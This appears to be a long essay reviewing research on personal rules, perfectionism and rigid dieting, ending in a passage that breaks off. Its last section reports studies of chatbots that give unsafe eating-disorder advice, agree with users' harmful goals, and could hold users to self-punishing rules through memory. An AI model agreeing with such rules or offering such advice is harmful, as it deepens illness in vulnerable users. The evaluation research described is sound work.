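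In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole theorize that a personal rule might work because a person who is unsure of her willpower treats a lapse as a precedent. If Ruth eats late tonight, she has evidence that she will do it again, so more than one meal is at stake. Seeing a temptation as one of a series would therefore make it easier to resist.

Khan and Dhar, in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite. More people chose something indulgent over something virtuous when the choice was presented as the first of several similar ones than when it was presented alone. Someone who expects to choose again next week can tell herself that she will be good then. Both results could be right if seeing a choice as part of a series helps only people who have already committed to a rule for the series. An assistant that merely showed Ruth how many more dinners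 she would eat this month might make her more relaxed about tonight's.

People may also choose differently when setting a policy than when deciding an individual case. The experiments in *The Policy-People Gap* asked people to choose between a college applicant with higher scores and more advantages and one with lower scores and fewer advantages. In one experiment with 2,016 people, 70% of choices between two individual applicants favoured the higher scorer, but only 39% of choices between policies favoured higher scorers.

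The gap depended on how people framed the policy. In an experiment with 807 people, 65% chose the higher scorer when deciding about individuals, 51% when setting a narrow policy and 41% when setting an abstract one. In a hiring experiment with 859 people, a narrow policy made almost no difference. The participants were selecting other people, so the gap may come from ideas about fairness and may not appear when people decide about their own evenings. Still, "no weekday invitations" is an abstract rule, and Ruth might have answered differently in January if someone had asked her about a choir on Wednesdays. The experiments don't show which answer would be the better guide to what she cares about.

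People can also handle temptation without a rule. *Self-control in daily life* covers 4,462 desires that people reported during their day. They used at least one strategy to control a desire 89% of the time. Many strategies, including simply holding back, were about equally effective, and using several together worked especially well. Someone who rarely gives in to a temptation may therefore have no policy about it.

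### Planful people

People also differ in how much they plan. In *Planfulness*, Ludwig, Srivastava and Berkman (2018) introduced a questionnaire to measure this. They define planfulness as a tendency to think about goals in ways that make reaching them more likely. It includes devising rules of thumb so that decisions don't have to be made in the moment, and keeping a distant goal in mind while attending to the present. People who score high probably like having policies, though they don't necessarily have many.

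The same researchers then tracked the physical activity of 282 people over 20 weeks in *Predicting Exercise With a Personality Facet* (2019) and found that people who scored higher on planfulness exercised more. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology cautions that the design can't show that planful thinking causes people to stick to their fitness goals. Planful people may share some other trait that helps them do so, or, unlike Morton's shift workers, they may have lives that make both planning and exercise easier.

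The researchers also asked participants to write about their goals, and expected successful people to describe their planning in detail. According to Neuroscience News' *Personality feature that could predict how often you exercise identified*, they were surprised to find no relation between what people wrote and how they pursued their goals. This matters for an assistant that knows its user mainly through her writing. Ruth could have written three careful paragraphs in January or a single line, and the assistant would have learned little from either about whether she would run.

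Eubanks, Baumeister and Seligman (2023) surveyed 1,541 full-time workers in the United States about how they think ahead and act on their plans. Those who did this more reported being more satisfied with life, more productive at work, and less anxious and depressed. But depression can make it hard to plan, so the link may run in the other direction. BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells coaching, took part in the research. The researchers' definition of good planning includes carrying out plans flexibly, so the survey can't separate the benefits of having a plan from those of being willing to change it.

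### What if-then plans achieve

Experiments are better at isolating the effect of a plan, because researchers can ask only some of the participants to make one. Most use implementation intentions, or if-then plans, which tie an action to a situation. For example, Ruth might decide that if she has finished her coffee, then she will put on her running shoes. This plan is a small policy if she means it to apply every morning.

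*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis, combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans raised goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. The latest meta-analysis, from 2024, combined 642 tests covering thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations. This means the average person with a plan would do better than about 61% of people without one at the low end of that range, and about 75% at the high end. The plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

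In *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*, Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020) pooled earlier meta-analyses covering many kinds of goals and groups of people. Gollwitzer developed the idea of implementation intentions, and he and Sheeran have done much of the reviewing of the evidence for it, but hundreds of tests make it hard to doubt that the technique often helps. Wood and colleagues used it with their own participants, requiring them to describe how they would remember to fill in a diary each hour and to sign a contract promising to do so.

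These experiments mostly measure whether people do what they set out to do, not whether it was still worth doing. If a plan led Ruth to finish a book she had stopped believing in, that would count as a success.

### Other routes to the same goal

A specific plan can also make its goal harder to reach. In *Committed but Closed-Minded*, E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister (2012) found that people with a specific plan were more likely to miss other ways of reaching their goal. This is compatible with the meta-analyses, because a plan makes someone quick to recognize the opportunity she planned for. That helps if the opportunity comes and is the best one available, but she may pass up a better one that comes first.

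Masicampo and Baumeister's experiments kept the goal the same and changed only the route to it, so they don't show that plans prevent people from discovering new goals. The researchers also arranged the alternatives, and someone with a plan for her whole summer would have more time to notice an alternative than a participant in a laboratory. But an assistant could make the effect last. If Ruth plans to meet her friends on Sundays, and the assistant filters out everything else that might give her company, she won't get that extra time to notice other options.

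*Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* (John Beshears, Hae Nim Lee, Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar trade-off in a field experiment with more than 2,500 Google employees. For about a month, the researchers paid some employees for visiting the company gym during a daily two-hour window that the employees had planned, and paid others for visiting at any time of day. If a regular time builds a habit, the employees with the fixed window should have kept going longer after the payments stopped.

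Instead, they went less often than the others, both during the month and afterwards. Some of the difference during the month is unsurprising, because a visit outside the window earned them nothing. But when the researchers compared subgroups that had exercised about equally often while the payments lasted, attendance still fell further afterwards among those with the fixed window. In *How to Change* (2021), Milkman explains that people paid for a fixed time learned to go at that time or not at all, while those with more freedom learned to go later if something came up.

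Google's employees had a gym at work and a good deal of control over their day, and being paid may have changed how they thought about the plan. The experiment also compared fixed incentives with flexible ones, not a personal policy with no policy. Both groups had reason to exercise regularly, but their incentives differed in how tightly they tied exercise to a set time. For Ruth, this means that "run every day, before breakfast if possible" may last longer than "run at seven".

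### When people are unsure whether to change

The gym-goers still wanted to exercise, but Steven Levitt studied people who were unsure whether to carry on with something at all. In the experiment he reports in *Heads or Tails* (2021), more than 20,000 such people let a website toss a coin for them. Some were considering a major change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship. One side of the coin meant making the change and the other meant staying as they were. Levitt asked how they were doing two and six months later.

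People who made a major change were happier than those who didn't, but they may have been the ones with the best prospects. The coin toss helps with this problem because its result was random. People whose toss came up for change were about 25% more likely to make one than those whose toss came up for staying put, and six months later they were happier on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major decisions.

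The finding applies to people who were so undecided that they consulted a coin on a website, and who then answered a survey about it. It is not evidence about people who are content with their jobs. Six months is also too short to show how a change eventually turned out. Levitt's subjects reported their own happiness, and someone who has just left a marriage has a motive to believe that she was right.

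If Ruth is undecided about her book, though, she resembles these people. Bratman's plan conservatism gives her earlier decision some extra weight, which would tip an even choice towards carrying on. Levitt's result suggests that people in her position may already be too inclined to carry on. If so, an assistant that reminded her of her January rule would add to that bias, even if it left the decision to her. This doesn't mean the assistant should tell her to quit, because an average over many people's decisions can't show whether a change would help her.

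### Following a rule after the payoffs change

Levitt's subjects knew they had a decision to make, but people sometimes don't notice when a rule they follow has stopped working. Behavioural psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by giving people simple tasks, telling some of them how to do well, and then changing what earns a reward.

Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews (1981), in *Uninstructed Human Responding*, had students press buttons for points they could exchange for money. At first, slow pressing paid, which some students learned gradually from the points they received and others learned from instructions. When the researchers relaxed the requirement so that faster pressing would have paid better, those who had learned from experience usually sped up, while those who had received instructions mostly kept pressing slowly.

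In *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding*, Steven Hayes, Aaron Brownstein, Robert Zettle and colleagues (1986) gave students a task that rewarded fast pressing at some times and slow pressing at others. Students with accurate instructions quickly did what the task rewarded. When the researchers stopped the rewards, many of these students carried on as before, while students who had found the pattern for themselves tended to change what they were doing.

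Someone who follows a good rule can fail to notice how little she is learning. As long as nothing changes, she does at least as well as someone who experiments, and often better, but she may learn less about what would happen if she did something else. Ruth has eaten nothing after seven since January, so she doesn't know whether a later supper would still disturb her sleep.

People drop a bad rule when they can see what they lose by following it. In Mark Galizio's *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior* (1979), people turned a handle to avoid losing money and were given instructions that were sometimes false. They stopped following false instructions once these led to losses, but tended to keep following those that only made them do unnecessary work. This is worrying for Ruth's rule about invitations, because the friendships and evenings she misses by following it never happen, so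 she may not see them as losses.

Each of these experiments involved few people and short sessions, and pressing buttons for points is very different from deciding how to live. The instructions also came from the researcher. Students may have kept following them out of politeness or because they assumed the researcher knew something they didn't, whereas Ruth made her own rules and can ask herself why she made them. But when an assistant repeats her rule to her six months later, her position is a little more like the students', because she hears an instruction from something that seems knowledgeable.

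People can be slow to adapt even when they aren't following a rule. Buyalskaya (2021) used field data on frequently repeated behaviours, such as exercise and hand washing, to study habits that persist after their rewards change. If Ruth is still running in June on a knee that hurts, she may be following her policy, or she may be running without thinking about it. Reconsidering the policy would help in the first case, but in the second she might do better to put her running shoes out of sight.

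### Where firmness pays

The chapter *Second-Order Decisions* recommends firm rules over other ways of simplifying decisions when someone faces many similar decisions and planning ahead matters. Such rules take work to design but save work later. When someone knows little about what lies ahead, small, reversible steps make more sense.

This fits the experiments fairly well. If-then plans help most when a person is strongly motivated and knows what situation to expect. Ruth's rule about late meals is a reasonable candidate because dinner comes every day and she can easily foresee the temptation to eat late. Her rule about invitations is a worse candidate, since an invitation can be to almost anything and she learns little about the ones she turns down. She could still keep it for the last month before a deadline, when there is little time for anything unexpected to become more important than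 the book.

Sticking to a goal needn't mean refusing every exception. Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, sampled people's daily experiences and found that those high in self-control faced fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. They also gave in selectively, when it would do their goals little harm, and people who did this felt better. The researchers leave open whether this selectivity was deliberate. The finding is a correlation, and someone for whom self-control comes easily can safely make an exception that would cause someone else to fail. A person who is trying to stop drinking may be safer with a rule that allows no exceptions, while an equally rigid rule about dieting can itself do harm.

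A person can also plan when to think again. When psychologists asked people to form if-then plans to deliberate, those who formed them adjusted their decisions more to new information. So how specific a plan is may matter less than what it calls for when things change. Ruth could add to her running rule that if her knee hurts for three days in a row, she will stop and see a doctor. Then she wouldn't have to work out each morning whether she was making excuses.

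## How a personal rule becomes self-punishing

A rule to stop running when her knee hurts protects Ruth only if she can stop without thinking less of herself. Some people can't, and when they break one of their own rules, they criticize themselves or make up for it with extra effort. They keep the rule even though it harms them. Psychologists have studied such self-punishing rules mainly in perfectionists, dieters and people who exercise compulsively.

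### The model of clinical perfectionism

In *Clinical perfectionism* (2002), Shafran, Cooper and Fairburn drew on work with patients who had eating disorders to propose an account that therapists still use. They define clinical perfectionism as judging oneself too much by whether one pursues and meets one's own demanding standards, in at least one important part of life, and continuing despite the harm. High standards alone don't qualify. A pianist who practises six hours a day may shrug off a bad concert rather than decide that she is worthless.

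In this model, a person whose self-worth rests on meeting her standards turns them into rigid rules about what she "must" or "should" do. According to *Overcoming Perfectionism* (Kothari, Egan and colleagues, 2016), she then counts nearly meeting a standard as failing. She pays more attention to criticism than to praise and discounts her successes, so she often concludes that she has failed. She then criticizes herself, and her fear of failing again leads her to check her work repeatedly, do far more than the task needs, or put the task off. If she does meet the standard, she decides that it wasn't demanding enough and raises it.

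Ruth, for example, might start running five kilometres a day in January for her health. By March she feels lazy each day until she has run, and disciplined afterwards, and she tells herself that she must run. After running every day in April, she decides that anyone could run five kilometres and moves up to eight. In June her knee hurts and she stops after three. Under her rule, a short run is a missed run, and the months of running before it don't count. She lies awake calling herself weak, and the next day she runs thirteen kilometres to make up the missing five. Her knee gets worse, so she is more likely to fail again.

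*The impact of manipulating personal standards on eating attitudes and behaviour* (Shafran, Lee and colleagues, 2006) tested part of the model by changing people's standards for a day. Forty-one women with no history of eating disorders signed a contract to do everything for 24 hours either to the highest possible standard or to a minimal one. The high-standard contract gave the example of reparking a car that was slightly crooked. Neither contract mentioned food, but the women who signed the high-standard one ate fewer high-calorie foods, tried harder to eat less, and felt more regret after eating. They also judged themselves more by their achievements, feared failure more, and noticed their successes less.

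The experiment suggests that demanding standards can lead to other parts of the cycle, even when someone else proposed the standards. But the women with high standards didn't report more guilt after eating, and the experiment covered only one day. No group spent the day as usual, so some of the difference may come from the women who had agreed to take it easy.

Researchers know less about whether success leads people to raise their standards. Krause (2021) objects that earlier studies used tasks that participants had not chosen and cared little about. In BOLD's *The trap of academic success*, researchers report that students' high performance predicted later increases in perfectionism, including more worry. They suggest that students who reach a high goal see that they can do it and aim higher. A patient in *A Sisyphean task*, a study of people with eating disorders, had planned to stop striving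 after ninth grade but started again when new classmates thought the patient was clever and asked for help.

The classmates' part in this story fits the main criticism of the model. *Perfectionism is multidimensional* argues that perfectionism also involves relations with other people, which an account of a person's own standards leaves out. For example, Ruth might run every day because she believes her sister would look down on her if she stopped. Riley, Lee and colleagues (2007), a group that includes the three researchers who proposed the model, agree in *A randomised controlled trial of cognitive-behaviour therapy for clinical perfectionism* that such forms of perfectionism cause problems too. They say they kept the model narrow so that they could find out what maintains one form of perfectionism and design a short treatment for it.

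### Turning rules into guidelines

The treatment is a form of cognitive behaviour therapy, which helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In one part of it, people turn their rules into guidelines. Kothari and colleagues describe an online version that teaches this with the slogan "Rules break, guidelines bend". Ruth might replace "I must run eight kilometres every day" with "I like to run most days, and I rest when my knee hurts".

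Ruth probably won't believe the new version just because she has written it down, so the therapist also has her test the old one. She may be sure that if she skips Tuesday's run, she will feel disgusted with herself all week and never run again. She writes down this prediction, skips the run and records what happens. Someone who checks her work many times can try checking it only occasionally and compare the results. Other exercises use surveys, so Ruth could ask other runners how often they rest. Later sessions encourage her to base her self-worth on more parts of her life, so that one bad run matters less.

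Riley and colleagues gave 20 people ten sessions of this therapy, half of them after an eight-week wait. Fifteen of the 20 improved substantially, and the group's gains lasted through the 16-week follow-up. But by then the people who had waited had also received the therapy, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

*The efficacy of randomised controlled trials of cognitive behaviour therapy for perfectionism* (Galloway, Watson and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 trials with 912 participants. The therapy reduced concern over mistakes by 0.89 standard deviations and depression by 0.60. Few of the trials compared the therapy with another treatment.

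Smith and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic test of the efficacy of cognitive behavioural therapy for perfectionism*, reanalysed 16 trials and reached a less favourable conclusion. They confirmed several benefits at the end of treatment but found no significant differences between treated and untreated people at follow-up. Overall, 27% of participants dropped out, and treated people were more likely to do so. They also did not find a significant effect on self-esteem, which is a difficulty for a model based on self-worth, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

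Egan, Wade and colleagues (2023) replied in *Towards High Standards of Evidence for Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Perfectionism* that the reanalysis had too few studies to detect many effects, and was wrong to treat dropping out as a sign that people couldn't tolerate the therapy. In a rejoinder, *Towards higher standards and improved treatments for perfectionism*, Smith's group maintained that many participants don't improve reliably or lastingly. Egan's group is right that a non-significant result from a handful of trials doesn't show that the benefit disappears, but how long it lasts remains uncertain.

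Newer trials have tested self-help versions. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025, *Efficacy of Internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy for reducing perfectionistic strivings*) gave Korean participants a five-week online course without a therapist. Participants' concern over mistakes fell by 0.65 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, but 39 of the 101 people in the trial didn't complete the final assessment. Bowers, Levin and colleagues (2025, *A randomized controlled trial of self-help acceptance and commitment therapy*) gave 74 students one of two self-help books. One was based on cognitive behaviour therapy and the other on acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to accept difficult thoughts while acting on their values. Both books reduced perfectionism more than waiting did, but neither reduced anxiety or depression.

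Turning rules into guidelines is a sensible technique, but it has little direct evidence of its own, and it remains unclear how much of the improvement comes from working on the rules. *The relationship between perfectionism and treatment outcomes* (Tang, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,904 people who started an online course for generalized anxiety. Their perfectionism fell too, although the course didn't target it. The study had no untreated group, so some of that fall could have happened without the course. *Coming of age* (2023), a review of the therapy's first 21 years, calls for trials that separate its components.

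### Rigid and flexible control of eating

Psychologists who study dieting draw a similar line between rules and guidelines. Joachim Westenhoefer distinguished rigid from flexible control of eating. Nicholls, Vartanian and colleagues explain in *Flexible or rigid control of eating scale* (2025) that a rigid dieter sorts foods into good and bad, sets a strict limit, and sees the diet as either intact or broken. A flexible dieter usually avoids certain foods but eats them in small amounts or on special occasions. *Towards a Sustainable Nutrition Paradigm in Physique Sport* counts skipping meals to control weight as rigid, and eating healthier food after an unhealthy meal as flexible. So making up for a lapse isn't always a sign of self-punishment.

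People who control their eating rigidly tend to do worse than those who control it flexibly. In studies that Nicholls and colleagues review, rigid dieters were more likely to use laxatives or vomiting to control their weight, while flexible dieters were more likely to exercise. Flexible control was also linked to better long-term weight management. In a French survey, *Validation of the Flexible and Rigid Cognitive Restraint Scales*, people with more rigid control reported more uncontrolled eating, lower self-esteem and less satisfaction with life, but flexible control had no such links.

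These findings are less certain than they seem, for two reasons. Rigid dieting may cause weight gain, but people who are gaining weight may also turn to strict rules. The older questionnaires also often failed to separate rigid from flexible dieting, so people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. For example, they counted calorie counting to control one's weight as rigid, but the similar habit of stopping after one's "quota of calories" as flexible.

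Nicholls and colleagues therefore developed a new questionnaire with three samples totalling 1,048 women. It measures strict behaviour separately from distress, such as feeling like a failure after eating something one would normally not allow oneself. In the first sample, the correlation between the two was 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so many women must have followed strict rules without much distress or felt distress without strict rules. Ruth's rule against eating after seven is strict, but to tell whether it is self-punishing, one would need to know how she feels after eating a sandwich at nine.

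Strictness can also turn a small lapse into a large one. *Overeating in Restrained and Unrestrained Eaters* (Polivy and Herman, 2020) describes experiments in which people drank a milkshake and then tasted and rated other food. After a 15-ounce milkshake, people who weren't dieting ate less of the food, but chronic dieters ate more. Polivy and Herman call this the "what the hell" effect. The dieter reasons that the diet is already broken, so she may as well enjoy herself for now. In another study, dieters ate more after a food they regarded as forbidden, but not after a permitted food with the same number of calories. Merely expecting to eat a forbidden food also led dieters to eat more.

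Some researchers have failed to replicate the milkshake result, according to *Do restrained eaters show increased BMI, food craving and disinhibited eating?*. Polivy and Herman themselves question whether the dieters were overeating, since some may have eaten nothing else that day. The experiments with forbidden foods still suggest that what a lapse means to someone can matter more than its size. One biscuit at eight will do Ruth little harm, but if she decides that the evening is ruined, she may finish the packet.

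This result is awkward for Bénabou and Tirole's theory that a personal rule works because each lapse counts as a precedent. If eating a biscuit sets a precedent, Ruth has a stronger reason not to eat it. But once she has eaten it, she also has more to feel bad about and less reason to stop at one.

### Compulsive exercise and work

Exercise is compulsive when a person feels driven to do it and feels guilty or anxious when she can't. The amount she does is a poor guide, since a marathon runner who trains for two hours a day may enjoy a week off, while someone else can't miss a twenty-minute jog without feeling wretched.

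Much of the research concerns people with eating disorders. *Perfectionism and compulsive exercise*, a review, cites a study of more than 7,000 people with a current or past eating disorder. Those who exercised compulsively had more severe symptoms, more depression and anxiety, and more thoughts of suicide. Patients are also less likely to recover if their compulsive exercise goes untreated. The review links compulsive exercise to perfectionism but can't show that one causes the other. Its findings also may not apply to a runner like Ruth, who has no eating disorder.

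Guilt can make such a rule hard to test. If Ruth feels guilty on the sofa, goes out on her bad knee and feels better, she will probably conclude that she needed the run. She won't learn whether the guilt would have faded by bedtime. She could find out by skipping a run as an experiment.

Compulsive working follows the same pattern. The person feels she ought to be working whenever she isn't, and a free evening makes her feel guilty. Long hours don't prove that someone works compulsively, because people also work late when they love the job or need the money. Riley and colleagues list both overworking and overtraining among the habits that keep perfectionism going. Other people may find compulsive work harder to recognize as a problem, because they benefit from it. A friend who sees Ruth limping will tell her to rest, but her publisher may only thank her for working every evening.

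### When the person endorses the rule

Many people with self-punishing rules wish they could drop them. Bratman's theory handles these cases easily, because a rule that someone wants to drop doesn't represent where she stands. Cases where people endorse the rule are harder.

Suppose Ruth runs under a policy of treating any drop in effort as a reason to think less of herself, and of giving pain no weight against training. She has held it since she was fifteen. She has thought about it, believes it made her who she is, and wants it to keep guiding her. It conflicts with none of her other self-governing policies, and she doesn't hold it just because it is useful. The policy is ruining her knee, yet it seems to meet Bratman's conditions and therefore to speak for her.

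A defender of Bratman could reply that most people also care about their health and their friends. If Ruth has a policy of protecting either, it conflicts with her running policy, so she isn't satisfied with the running policy in Bratman's sense. This reply probably covers many real cases. But Kothari and colleagues describe rules that come to dominate people's lives. The more of a person's other policies such a rule displaces, the fewer remain to conflict with it, and the more easily it passes Bratman's test.

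Another reply relies on the requirement that a policy's content match its function. If Ruth says she runs for her health but really runs to keep away the feeling that she is worthless, her policy fails this requirement, as the policy of Millgram's procrastinating writer did. This reply works when people misdescribe their rules, but not when someone says plainly that she runs because she would be worthless otherwise. She describes the policy's function accurately, but her belief about her worth is wrong.

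Ruth may hold her running policy only to escape guilt, which would make it merely expedient, but her guilt alone doesn't show this. Sarah, who values honesty, would feel guilty about lying, and nobody would conclude that she is honest only to avoid guilt. One could ask whether Ruth would still want to run through pain if missing a day no longer lowered her opinion of herself. If she wouldn't, then she does hold the policy only to escape guilt. But she may answer that a person who felt nothing after missing a day would have stopped caring about the right things, just as Sarah might say of someone who lied without remorse.

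Bratman also gives weight to whether a person would later regret what she did, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Regret is a poor guide here because the rule can produce it. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, a single day of high standards made women regret more of what they ate. Ruth regrets the days she rested but not the days she ran on a swollen knee, so she would keep the rule if she went by her regrets.

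A defender might say instead that Ruth would drop the policy if she knew what it was doing to her. Treatment results support this somewhat, since many people loosen their rules after testing them. Her policy may rest on a false prediction, such as that one day's rest will make her give up running. But some people don't improve, and a person could know every fact about her knee and still think the running worth it. The defender would also be giving authority to the policy Ruth would have if she knew more, which is closer to Railton's theory than to Bratman's.

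Bratman's best reply is that the policy speaks for Ruth, but that this doesn't make it good for her. His theory explains what self-government is, and people can govern themselves badly. This reply fits the clinical evidence and doesn't require him to claim that everyone with a harmful rule secretly rejects it. But it weakens the practical argument for helping people keep their policies. If a policy can speak for Ruth and still harm her, her sincere endorsement doesn't by itself give a friend enough reason to help her keep it.

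## What AI systems do with harmful rules about food, exercise and work

An AI assistant could strengthen a self-punishing rule in several ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Suppose Ruth's rule against eating after seven has become self-punishing, and she feels like a failure when she eats a sandwich at nine. An assistant might give her harmful information, such as dieting advice that suits most people but is dangerous for her. It might do what she asks and help her plan to eat less the next day to make up for the sandwich. Or it might remember her rule and tell her at ten to seven every evening that she has ten minutes left to eat.

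A chatbot with no memory can give bad advice or agree too readily. One that tracks a user's policies can also keep holding the user to a harmful rule. Most tests of AI systems and eating disorders use single messages, so they measure bad advice better than the effects of months of reminders.

### Advice that is wrong for the person asking

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight-loss advice. According to the association's explanation, recounted in *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), Tessa's designers had limited it to prewritten answers, but the company that supplied the technology switched it to a generative model without the association's knowledge. The new model could compose answers that no specialist had approved. Ordinary dieting advice is risky for the people Tessa served, so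 it could do harm without remembering anyone's rules.

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about what generative AI might do to people vulnerable to eating disorders. They sorted the risks into seven kinds:

- giving generalized health advice
- encouraging disordered behaviour
- helping people conceal symptoms
- creating "thinspiration", which glamorizes thinness
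- reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself
- directing too much attention to the body
- spreading narrow views of who has eating disorders

The experts stressed that the same advice can help one person and harm another. A doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes, but it could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. One expert warned that people with anorexia may treat general information about normal diet or exercise as a rule.

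That warning applies especially to an assistant with a memory. Suppose it mentions to Ruth that some people sleep better if they stop eating early, and she tells it she has made this a rule. If the assistant stores the rule as her policy, it will be holding her to its own advice. The interviews can't show how often this happens, since they collected expert opinion and didn't test any system.

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to different signs of risk. They generated 11,712 prompts, each combining a context with a request, and gave them to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The context could be neutral, such as "I want to eat well", or risky, with the user disclosing an eating disorder or giving a misleading reason for asking, such as being a doctor. The request could also be neutral, such as whether the user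 can eat butter, or risky, such as a meal plan with far too few calories. A co-author who is a clinician specializing in eating disorders then rated 268 of the answers.

The clinician judged only 44.7% of these answers safe. Every full refusal counted as safe, so all the unsafe answers gave advice. The table shows what percentage of the answers that gave advice were rated unsafe by the clinician.

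| Context and request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 4.3% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 91.3% | gave no advice | 66.7% |
| Both risky | 68.2% | 0% | 90.0% |

Pucci and colleagues summarize these results by saying that up to about 30% of answers to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. But the 68.2% is for Qwen alone, when both parts of the prompt were risky. Qwen did worse when a user disclosed an eating disorder and then asked an ordinary question. Each percentage is based on at most 23 answers, so small differences mean little. The clearest result is that all three models usually gave unsafe advice when a risky request came with no sign of illness.

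The researchers also used keyword rules to count refusals across the full set of answers. By that count, Qwen fully refused 69.5% of the prompts in which both parts were risky. Yet the clinician's sample of 22 such answers contained no full refusals, so the automatic count may overstate the models' caution.

Even a safe refusal may not be a good answer. If someone with anorexia asks whether she can eat butter and the model refuses to discuss it, she may take the refusal as a no. The specialists Pucci and colleagues consulted wanted responses to balance safety with empathy, and doubted that sending people to a factsheet would be enough.

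The models' wording could also reinforce a harmful rule. Nearly all the answers that complied with a request contained what the researchers call food noise, such as talk of calories, restriction or "clean" eating. Answers tended to contain more of it when the request mentioned calories, so someone who already counts calories would probably get more of this language.

In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply to 3,634 real posts from Reddit communities, and clinicians examined 100 of the replies. All four models produced some harmful content. Some replies favoured weight loss or reinforced disordered behaviour, and others missed emotional cues. The clinicians didn't review the human replies in the same way, so the study doesn't show that people on Reddit give safer advice.

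### Larger models and information about the user

The three models that Pucci and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger open models, including GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters. They used 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. Each model answered every question without a user profile, and again with 16 versions of a short profile. The profiles varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and 70% of them also mentioned an eating disorder.

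Another AI model, Claude, graded the answers on the seven risks that Winecoff and Klyman identified. A score of 100% meant low risk on all seven. With profiles, GLM-5.2 scored 82.8%, Gemma 4 79.5% and Qwen3.6 67.7%. The models scored worst on avoiding generalized advice and avoiding encouragement of disordered behaviour, and best on not helping people hide their symptoms. They almost never refused to answer.

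A clinician checked Claude's grading of answers to 30 of the questions and agreed with its risk level 74% of the time. Where they disagreed, Claude more often rated the risk too low, so the answers may have been less safe than these scores indicate.

When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, the models' average scores rose by 10 to 14 points. This is evidence in favour of giving assistants memory, because an assistant that remembered Ruth's history could give her safer advice without making her explain it again.

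But memory won't help in this way if it leaves out health, as Claude's does by default, or if users disclose nothing because they think their behaviour is healthy.

The models also gave safer answers to people who fitted a stereotype. Answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than answers to those with a high BMI in two of the models, and 25 points higher in Qwen. The gaps for gender and race were generally under five points, but answers to women scored higher than answers to men, and answers to white users scored higher than answers to Black or Asian users. A heavier woman would therefore tend to get less careful advice than a thin woman with the same harmful rule.

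Among commercial models, newer versions have not always been safer. *Beyond Simulations* compared several of OpenAI's models with Ash, a mental health chatbot, on prompts designed to elicit harmful content. On the eating-disorder prompts, 18% of GPT-5's answers were harmful, compared with 58% for GPT-5.1, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 8.4% for Ash. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, GPT-5's rate rose to 34% and Ash's to 18%. These prompts test whether a model will supply harmful information, so the results provide little evidence of how it treats someone whose rule sounds sensible.

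### Agreement during a conversation

People with harmful rules often describe them as discipline. mpathic, an AI safety company founded by clinicians, tested how AI models respond to such descriptions. Clinicians wrote multi-turn conversations in which signs of an eating disorder appeared as dieting, fitness, discipline or improving one's health, and other clinicians judged the models' replies. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) reports that all the models did worse in these conversations than in ones about suicide, where people often state the risk more openly.

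The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their makers have since released newer ones. mpathic works for several leading AI companies, so it has a reason not to embarrass them, but also a reason to publicize problems it can help them fix.

mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser blames part of the problem on agreement. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Schlosser explains that a model trying to be helpful usually wants to agree with the user, even if the user's goal is harmful. Schlosser adds that advice tends to get worse as a conversation goes on.

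*Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, argues that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, which makes the chatbots agreeable and "unwitting collaborators" in an illness. It advises people with eating disorders to avoid AI companions until safe, specialized ones exist. The argument about incentives is plausible, but the commentary doesn't compare people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't.

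Chatbots don't always go along with a harmful plan. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* quotes a reply in which Claude advised an imagined teenager not to diet in response to someone's hurtful comment. The cause of her distress was plain in that case, but if she had written that she was finally getting disciplined about food, Claude would have had less evidence of a problem.

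When a model endorses a dangerously strict diet, it can be hard to tell whether it is agreeing with the user or failing to recognize the danger. Researchers could test this by having one simulated user defend a rule and another doubt it, with everything else the same. If the advice changed to suit each user, agreement would be the more likely explanation.

### A chatbot that remembered its users' plans

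An older study, *Private Yet Social* (2024), came much closer to policy tracking. Choi, Kim and colleagues built WellnessBot on GPT-4 and gave it to 26 women with eating disorders for ten days. Each woman first wrote a plan listing her goals, her warning signs and the coping strategies that had helped her. WellnessBot checked her messages for the warning signs and, when it found one, suggested her own strategies. It could also search earlier conversations, and at nine each evening it asked how her goals were going, unless she had already been chatting.

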